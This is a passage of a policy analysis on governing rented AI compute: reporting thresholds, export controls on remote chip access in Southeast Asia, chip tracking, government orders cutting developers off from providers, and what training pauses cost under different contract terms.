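Even two weeks is long enough for a 10²⁶-operation run on a cluster of this size, so a run could start and finish between reports. Requiring companies to report their plans can reveal such runs in advance, which is why the 2024 rule covered plans for the next six months. But that works only if the company already has a plan on the reporting date.

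Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how the rule would have worked. The companies announced it on 6 May 2026, three weeks after the 15 April reporting date. If Anthropic hadn't planned a large run by that date, its next report would have been due on 15 July. By then, it could have done about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it had received the whole site on 6 June and trained there without interruption. Commerce would then have sent its questions and waited up to 30 days for the answers.

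SpaceX would already have been reporting as the owner and would have had to update its information each quarter, but the draft didn't say that a new customer counted as a change. The draft listed four topics for Commerce's questions, mostly about models and their security. Commerce could have asked who was using Colossus 1, but SpaceX could have complied with the written rule without volunteering that information.

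Terminations would have been even harder to detect. If a provider gave notice on 16 January 2027, the contract would end on 16 April, one day after the next report. A customer that lost its cluster would have nothing to report unless it planned another large run. If the provider wanted the chips for its own model, Commerce might hear about the new run without learning that another developer had been using them.

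Reports triggered by events would suit short contracts better. If providers had to tell the government within a few days of signing a large contract, or of giving or receiving notice to end one, the government would learn of most exits nearly three months in advance. The provider is the obvious company to report, because it knows both the old and new customers and is still there after one replaces the other. This would involve little paperwork because so few companies operate clusters of this size.

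Such a rule would have to define which changes matter, because some of SpaceX and Anthropic's 2026 amendments may have affected only price. The reports would also be commercially sensitive, since a competitor could use them to work out when a developer will be short of compute. The 2024 proposal would have kept companies' answers confidential, and a contract register would need at least the same protection.

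Without such a rule, the exit terms became public mainly because SpaceX and Anthropic were selling shares.

### Is compute a good trigger?

Many of these measures rely on a threshold number of computing operations, which critics have opposed since the first drafts. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the September 2024 rule's use of compute thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, argues at greater length that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work.

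The compute needed to reach a given performance changes mainly because of algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that rate continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. Colossus 1 could perform that many operations in half a day. With a halving time of fourteen months, the figure would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵, still well below the American threshold.

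DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, was competitive with leading American models of the time, yet its training used only about a third of the EU's compute threshold. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common approximation for training compute is six operations per active weight for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3.

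Defenders reply that the largest developers use the better algorithms too. The most capable models have continued to come from very large training runs, so a high threshold still covers the companies at the frontier, even though it misses cheaper models that catch up later. This is a good answer if the aim is to watch the frontier, but a weaker one if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, because that ability is dangerous even when a cheaper model has it.

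How easily a regulator can change the threshold therefore matters. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. That would spare companies from duties as large runs became ordinary, but Commerce couldn't lower the threshold if a smaller run became dangerous. A 2025 bill for federal testing of advanced models would also start at 10²⁶ and require Congress to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

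Specialized models are a second problem. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A hundred H100s could perform that many operations in 29 days, for about $163,000 at March 2026 prices. A register of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second would not cover that rental, so a government worried about such models needs to monitor much smaller customers or control something other than compute.

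A third objection is that inference can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Even after calculating that total, developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once. Inference can also produce training data. The EU guidelines count compute used to generate synthetic data for a model, and the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither counts the compute that customers later use to run the model.

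This is a large omission for rented capacity. Anthropic reportedly took Colossus 1 mainly for inference. If so, a threshold for training runs would never apply there, no matter how many copies of Claude ran on the site. A trigger based on the cluster's peak speed would apply, because it doesn't depend on how the customer uses the chips.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look, but shouldn't determine what safety measures a developer must take. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a regulator can check it fairly cheaply. A capability test, as in Moran's bill, measures the danger more directly but needs a model to test, and by then the developer may already have returned the cluster.

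Spending thresholds avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a single training run. But because the FRONTIER Act totals spending over three years, it would identify established developers more reliably than a new company with a ninety-day contract.

The criticisms are strongest when a government uses compute to decide which models are dangerous. They matter less for a register of who controls large clusters, because better algorithms don't change who can switch the machines off. A register would still need a minimum cluster size, and smaller clusters would become worth registering as algorithms improved.

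## Can export controls reach chips that are rented rather than shipped?

Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have covered many data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Before then, a Chinese developer that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. The new rule's legal basis is uncertain because Congress hasn't clearly given the government power over remote access. The rule also depends on suppliers and data centers finding out who uses the chips.

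### Why renting a chip wasn't an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. The law behind those controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports (sending an item out of the United States), reexports (sending it from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changing its use or user within a foreign country). An item can be a physical good, software or technology (meaning technical information).

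If a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Jakarta, it sends code and data to the chip and receives the results, but the chip stays in Jakarta. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS published similar opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

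Some export rules can still apply to rentals. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that a customer who uses a network connection to reach controlled technology, such as a restricted chip design, may be receiving an export. US persons, including American companies and citizens, may also need a license to support certain military or weapons work abroad, even if they ship nothing. An American engineer who keeps a foreign cluster running for such work could therefore break the law even if the rental is legal.

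In October 2023 BIS also restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule covered chips for a Chinese company's own data center in Singapore. It was much less clear whether a chip that a Singaporean company bought and rented to a Chinese customer was "for" that customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve customers in China.

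### Three rentals by Chinese developers

The Wall Street Journal reported the best-documented case in late 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, rented about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The chips came in 32 GB200 racks, which the Indonesian operator bought only after finding its Chinese customer. Telepolis values the deal at up to $100 million. That is up to about $3.1 million a rack, which looks more like the price of the hardware than the rent.

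INF Tech couldn't have imported these chips into China. But shipping them to Indonesia didn't require a license at the time, and under BIS's older view of cloud services, the rental wasn't an export. The arrangement was apparently lawful unless someone involved knew the chips would serve a prohibited military or weapons purpose.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American cloud company Oracle. The arrangement became public in 2024, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, which describes it as a way to use restricted chips inside the United States. Renting out chips that stay in the country involves no export, so the legal gap was even wider than in Indonesia.

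The third case involves much larger developers, but less is known about it. Telepolis reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centers in Southeast Asia. The number of chips and the contract terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies rented dedicated clusters or ordinary cloud capacity.

These cases are probably a small part of the compute that Chinese companies access remotely. IAPS cites reports that these companies could remotely access the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%. That is more than twice the capacity of Colossus 1. INF Tech's chips would make up less than 1% of the 670,000.

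### What BIS tried first

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 15 January 2025) would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. It would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer could still have rented chips to train such a model, but would have needed a license to take the weights to China.

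Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but three days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. Even if BIS had enforced it, the control on weights would have missed many rentals. INF Tech's cluster, for example, would need about 500 days at 40% utilization to reach 10²⁶ operations.

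On 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) published a policy statement on providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It listed three activities that might need a license:

- sending advanced chips to a provider that will use them for such training
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, so that they do such training
- supporting such training as a US person.

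In each case, the license requirement depended on someone knowing that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Companies couldn't avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking how the model would be used. But a provider renting chips to an online retailer would normally have no reason to suspect either purpose. The statement also covered only training, so it didn't apply to a Chinese company that rented chips to run a finished model. BIS did warn that it could put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US goods, even if they hadn't broken any rule.

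### Conditions on chips sold to China

In January 2026 BIS began to consider licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, after previously refusing almost all of them. Because a Chinese buyer might rent out its chips, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached conditions on remote use. The buyer must screen its customers and keep out military users. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China and seven other countries. A buyer that sells cloud services may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the license without BIS's approval.

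This last condition applies to what a customer produces with the rented chips as well as to the chips themselves, which matters because the customer can keep a trained model after its access ends. But the condition would be hard to enforce inside China. The user list also covers only the users planned at the time of the application, and many of the names could change within a year if rental contracts are short.

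Under the January rule, BIS would consider a license for H200s going to a company in China, but it still presumed it would refuse one if the same company wanted the chips in Malaysia, where the US might find it easier to monitor them.

In May 2026 BIS told exporters that they still needed licenses to supply advanced chips to China-linked companies outside China, even though it wasn't enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Genuine data center operators that already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

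### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access in mid-November. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

The rule controls rentals indirectly, by requiring a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if the company doing so knows that a data center will use it to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that changing a chip's use to this purpose also requires a license. For example, a data center in Jakarta that bought its chips to serve Indonesian banks would need a license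 to later rent them to a Chinese developer, even though no chip moves.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also equals about 300 GB200s, and INF Tech's cluster would be more than seven times the threshold.

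The threshold applies to a single site or to "linked" sites that share work as one system. A developer might therefore stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. If the developer split one training run among them, BIS might treat the sites as linked, but the definition seems to have been written for a single operator's network.

Under the rule, an exporter must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center won't provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers Chinese companies that get compute or a trained model through an intermediary.

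BIS exempted commercial systems that only recommend products or content, which should help companies like ByteDance. But a customer could use the same chips to train a chatbot at other times, and the provider would have to detect the change in use.

BIS now also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company that meets the reporting rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, though other law firms list only the first five countries.

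### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS claims that its October 2023 rule already banned chip shipments for rentals to Chinese companies. If so, suppliers in deals like INF Tech's may have broken the law without realizing it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about such past deals "contestable". The statements are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that computing services weren't exports and its support for a bill to give it power over them.

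The November rule also treats existing rentals cautiously. Data centers already providing significant compute to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threatens their supply of new chips rather than punishing the rental itself. BIS may have chosen this approach because it has clearer authority over future chip shipments than over a service already running.

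The rule also doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States. Buying a chip in Texas and using it there isn't an export, and export law defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. On this reading, ByteDance could still rent chips from Oracle in the United States without a license under the new rule, though Oracle would have to follow the limits on support by US persons.

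The Remote Access Security Act would fix both problems by letting BIS require licenses for remote access. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network, whether the item is in the United States or abroad, if the Commerce Secretary decides that this use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

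Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version in December 2025. It covers customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who rent basic computing infrastructure. IAPS recommends also covering managed services, in which the cloud company runs the training software too, because a Chinese developer could use one to train the same model.

The House text might also cover access to finished models. That question came up in 2026, when the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access, but IAPS says it is unclear whether a model answering a foreign user's questions counts as an export under current law.

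The Senate had not passed either version by early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions, supported by McCormick, against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so these provisions had a much better chance of becoming law than they would in a separate bill.

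A weaker proposal from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that reports a large customer may lose that customer's rent, so voluntary reports would probably come mostly from providers that would have refused the customer anyway.

### Does renting defeat the purpose of the controls?

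Supporters of the House bill argued that renting chips should be restricted like buying them. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga said in the debate. Representative Michael Baumgartner gave mass surveillance, weapons development and hacking as examples of what a remote user could do. For training, renting is largely equivalent to owning, because a rented H100 makes the same adjustments to a model's weights as an H100 in Shanghai, and the developer can copy the finished weights home in minutes.

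The case for allowing rentals is that a provider can disconnect a customer, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. A rented chip is also harder to resell or hand to the military. By this logic, the January policy was riskier than allowing rentals, because it opened the way for H200s to enter China permanently.

How useful this control is to the United States depends on the provider. The US government can pressure Oracle directly. An Indonesian operator that bought its chips for one Chinese customer, however, has a strong reason to keep that customer and may have no replacement ready. The US government can threaten to block the operator's next shipment of chips, but that threat matters less if the operator doesn't plan to expand.

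Opponents also warn that limits will send customers to Chinese suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under weapons export rules and led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

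The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures don't support his argument about renting. Huawei grew while Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad fairly freely, and while Beijing was pressing them to buy Chinese ones. Even if renting kept customers dependent on American suppliers, they still bought large numbers of Chinese chips. They may have wanted all the compute they could get. If so, cutting off rentals would slow Chinese developers in the short run, and any boost to Huawei would come later, as its factories caught up.

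### Could a training run finish before the cutoff?

A provider that can end a contract on ninety days' notice can comply with a new rule without breaching it. A provider with a five-year take-or-pay contract may owe damages for ending it early, unless the contract allows termination when the law changes. Short terms make it easier to cut off a customer, but the customer could still do a lot of AI training during a ninety-day notice period.

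The table uses DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as a benchmark and assumes 40% utilization.

| Cluster | FLOP in 90 days | Time for a V3-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s, at the new threshold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 127 days |
| INF Tech's 2,300 GB200s | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 17 days |
| 220,000 H100s, as at Colossus 1 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | About 10 hours |

If INF Tech's provider had given ninety days' notice on 19 November, the contract would have ended on the deadline for getting a license. In those ninety days, the cluster could have trained five models the size of V3. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been less than a fifth complete, but the developer could have taken its latest checkpoint and looked for chips elsewhere.

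Ending a contract on notice is therefore too slow to stop a short run, and even a provider that can suspend service immediately has to know about the run before it ends. The threshold offers some protection because it keeps unlicensed clusters small enough that a V3-sized run takes months. That protection will weaken as better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs.

Short contracts also make the exporter's job harder. A chip supplier can check a data center's customers when it ships the chips, but a new tenant may be renting the whole cluster six months later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers shipping without a license must now warn the data center that a later switch to restricted customers needs BIS approval. After that, BIS mostly relies on the data center to request the approval.

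### What a chip's location can't show

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defense package, would direct Commerce to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a reply within 15 milliseconds of its request, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, which would allow Jakarta but rule out mainland China. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since network congestion could also cause the delay. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could respond in its place.

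The chip industry has objected to such requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Nvidia had raised similar doubts, but on 30 November it announced that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Eastland reports. The software can track where chips are for US government audits. Nvidia's change of position weakens the objection that the mechanisms are infeasible, although tracking chips is easier when the customer cooperates than when a smuggler is trying to defeat the system.

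Location checks wouldn't have revealed any of the three rentals. INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, rented chips that were in Indonesia, where their owner said they were, so an accurate tracker would only have confirmed their reported location. Location checks are useful against smuggling, and they may become more useful if the November rule works, because developers that can't rent chips have more reason to smuggle them.

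Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Those figures could show that a large cluster exists and is busy, but they might not change if a Chinese developer took it over.

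## Could governments slow or stop a developer through its compute contracts?

A government could cut off a developer's rented compute through its providers. As of December 2026, however, the United States appears to have no general law that lets an agency order a provider to disconnect a domestic AI company. The Pentagon came closest in February, when it told military contractors to end their commercial ties with Anthropic, but a court blocked that order within a month. Even a successful cutoff might not slow AI development overall, because the provider could rent the same chips to a competitor.

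### Four ways to act through a provider

| Route | What the provider would have to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension order | Disconnect the developer, possibly the same day | The government needs a law that authorizes the order |
| License condition | Turn away customers that have no license or break its terms | Works only if developers or providers need a license |
| Procurement ban | Keep the developer's products out of government work or, in a broad ban, drop the developer | Reaches only companies that sell to the government |
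| Emergency production powers | Fill government orders before the developer's | Redirects chips, and may not allow an order to leave them idle |

A suspension order would suit emergencies much better than a ninety-day exit. Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to prepare for a shutdown, but would not have let any official order one. During a suspension, a developer with a take-or-pay contract might still owe rent for chips that the government had forbidden it to use, unless the contract excuses payment when the law changes.

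Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Under a licensing system, a provider would have to turn away a large customer without a valid license. The US licenses chip exports, so it can set conditions for a data center in Jakarta that would use American chips. It has no similar control over a customer at Colossus 1 in Memphis because it doesn't license frontier training.

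The Defense Production Act, which Commerce used for its 2024 survey of developers, also lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other work. It generally protects companies from paying damages if those orders make them break other contracts. Under such an order, SpaceX might have to give Colossus 1 to a military project, even if the government had no complaint about Anthropic. Anthropic would lose the cluster, but the chips would stay in use.

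### What the Pentagon asked of contractors

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, all military contractors, suppliers and partners had to sever commercial ties with Anthropic.

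This went much further than a normal procurement ban, which limits what contractors may use in government work. Renting chips to Anthropic is also a commercial tie, so under this wording Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon, would each have had to choose between their military business and Anthropic's. SpaceX, which launches military satellites, would have faced the same choice when it signed with Anthropic in May.

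The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the designation under the first law was "illegal and baseless" and that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

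The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from government purchasing. The judges held that the Pentagon didn't have to show malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory send updates that changed it.

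The FASCSA designation requires far less of companies that sell compute. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. These duties cover buying and using Claude, not selling compute to Anthropic. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their clouds, so they may have to keep it out of work for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

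Providers kept renting compute to Anthropic after Hegseth formally issued the FASCSA designation on 3 March. Anthropic's current spending commitment to Google began in April, and its commitment to Amazon began in May, when it also signed with SpaceX. The designation therefore didn't stop companies with large military businesses from selling Anthropic more compute. But all three deals began after Judge Lin had blocked the broader order, so they don't show what the providers would have done if that order had stayed in effect.

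The dispute is still before the D.C. Circuit. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

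The ruling could also affect cloud providers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a provider that threatens to cut off the government over unpaid bills could now count as a supply-chain risk. If so, the Pentagon could pressure a provider directly, and the provider might drop a controversial customer without a formal order to protect its military contracts.

### What a pause costs under different contracts

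A developer can also stop training voluntarily, and its contracts determine how much rent it pays during the pause. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The table shows what a pause would cost if the developer left every rented chip idle and owed no termination fee.

| Contract at $3.1 billion a month | Six weeks | Three months | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
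| Take-or-pay with no exit | $4.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $18.6 billion | $37.2 billion |
| Ninety-day exit, already available | $4.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| SpaceX's October terms, pause from 1 December 2026 | $4.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $12.4–18.6 billion | $12.4–21.7 billion |
| Hourly rental | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In the second row, the developer gives notice on the first day of any pause longer than three months. In the third, it cannot give notice until the non-cancelable periods end in January and March.

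Exiting the contract saves the developer nothing if the pause lasts three months or less. On a six-month pause it saves $9.3 billion, but the developer then has no cluster when it wants to resume. If a similar cluster rented for 20% more, or an extra $620 million a month, the higher rent would use up the saving in 15 months. A developer that planned to resume after six months might therefore do better to keep paying for idle chips.

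If either side can end the contract on notice, the provider can also do so during a pause, perhaps because another customer has offered more, and the developer may then have nowhere to train. A long take-or-pay contract makes a long pause more expensive, but the developer can count on having its chips when it resumes training. Short contracts therefore make it cheaper to stop for good but do little to help a developer that only wants to pause.

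### Stopping training without stopping the chips

All of these figures overstate the likely cost, because a developer can use the same hardware for something else. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were narrower than a shutdown of their clusters.

In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued for common standards on that basis. An exit clause in a compute contract can't prevent a developer from losing ground to competitors during a pause.

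Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text.) The company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It also set up tightly restricted clusters to make its weights harder to steal, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei said the delay wasn't a response to any incident and called such measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

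Customers kept getting new models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Both companies said they meant to slow frontier work without stopping it.

Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use of Claude. If it had stopped all of that and found no other use for the chips, about $2 billion of SpaceX's $3.1 billion monthly rent would have been wasted. The real waste was probably far smaller, because Anthropic postponed only one model's pretraining and reportedly rented Colossus 1 mainly for inference.

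Switching a cluster from training to inference makes a pause in training easier to afford and harder to check. The cluster still uses power, so outsiders can't confirm the pause by checking whether the site is using power. They would need to know whether it was running training or inference. The developer may also keep making progress during the pause, since inference can produce training data.

### Does ending a contract slow AI development?

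If SpaceX ended Anthropic's contract, Anthropic would have less compute, but the total in use would stay the same unless the chips sat idle. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok or rent them to another customer, and the customer most able to pay would probably be another frontier developer. A government could therefore slow one company this way, but it would mostly change which company was ahead rather than slow the whole field.

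Even so, the transfer might slow progress a little. Machines can sit idle for weeks during a handover, and a cluster that is idle for a month loses about 8% of its yearly output. The new user may also get less useful work from the machines, as SpaceX reportedly would, but that depends on who takes over, and SpaceX has a strong incentive to improve.

Leaving a single site idle wouldn't have much effect. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 276,000 H100s, or roughly 2% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. World compute roughly tripled that year, and at that rate new chips would replace the site's capacity in about a week.

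For the total available for frontier models to fall, at least one of these would have to happen on a large scale:

- Owners switch chips off, or use them for work that doesn't advance frontier models.
- Every large developer accepts the same limit, so that none of them can use what another gives up.
- Providers cancel orders for new chips because they expect less demand, and old chips wear out faster than new ones arrive.

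Canceled orders would take years to have this effect, because clusters last several years and SpaceX alone plans to add around 10 gigawatts in 2027. Growth would slow long before the total fell. A credible threat of government suspensions could slow growth sooner by making loans harder to get. Lenders already dislike contracts that a customer can leave early, and would presumably dislike ones that a regulator could interrupt at any time.

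Some limits could even increase the compute available for research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that withheld its best model would need fewer chips to serve customers and could use the spare ones for training.

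### What collective limits would ask about compute

Several proposals try to solve this problem by making all frontier developers slow down together. Most of the developers' own proposals rely on measuring what models can do and do not restrict compute, while draft treaties limit hardware and training runs.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. Amodei wrote that pacing means giving companies and evaluators enough time to make models safe, not halting training.

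*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a US law. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Under the proposal, regulators could block a company from training or deploying a model above a threshold unless its safeguards had improved to match. After training a much more capable model, a developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

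A developer could comply with the waiting period without giving up any chips, because it could still use them to serve customers and run safety research. If it left the SpaceX capacity idle, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost it about $6 billion to $9 billion under either kind of contract, since the wait would be no longer than the notice period.

OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, also sets thresholds by capability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Diario TI notes that OpenAI gives government no specific role.

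Draft international agreements are much stricter about hardware. One draft treaty, by researchers who want to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries would also have to locate and monitor every cluster more powerful than about 16 H100s, compared with 100,000 H100s in the 2024 US proposal. A cluster of 16 H100s at 40% utilization would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while Colossus 1 could reach it in about two and a half hours. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made a similar proposal in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with an international body to enforce the cap.

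| Proposal | Limit on compute | How to check compliance | How rented capacity would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essays | No cap, but continued chip export controls | Evaluators inside each company, plus government or licensed testers | Wherever the developer uses it |
| OpenAI's November proposal | None | Shared capability measures | Only through its effect on the model |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring of almost all clusters | Chip tracking and checks on what the chips do | At the site, whoever rents it |

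An evaluator inside Anthropic could in principle see a training run whether it took place at Colossus 1 or on Google's TPUs. This works well with short contracts because the evaluator stays with the developer when it changes providers. After the developer returns a cluster, however, the next customer might have no evaluators. A treaty that registers the site would cover that customer too, but if a large cluster can reach the treaty's compute limit in hours, inspectors would have to monitor the site continuously instead of reading quarterly reports.

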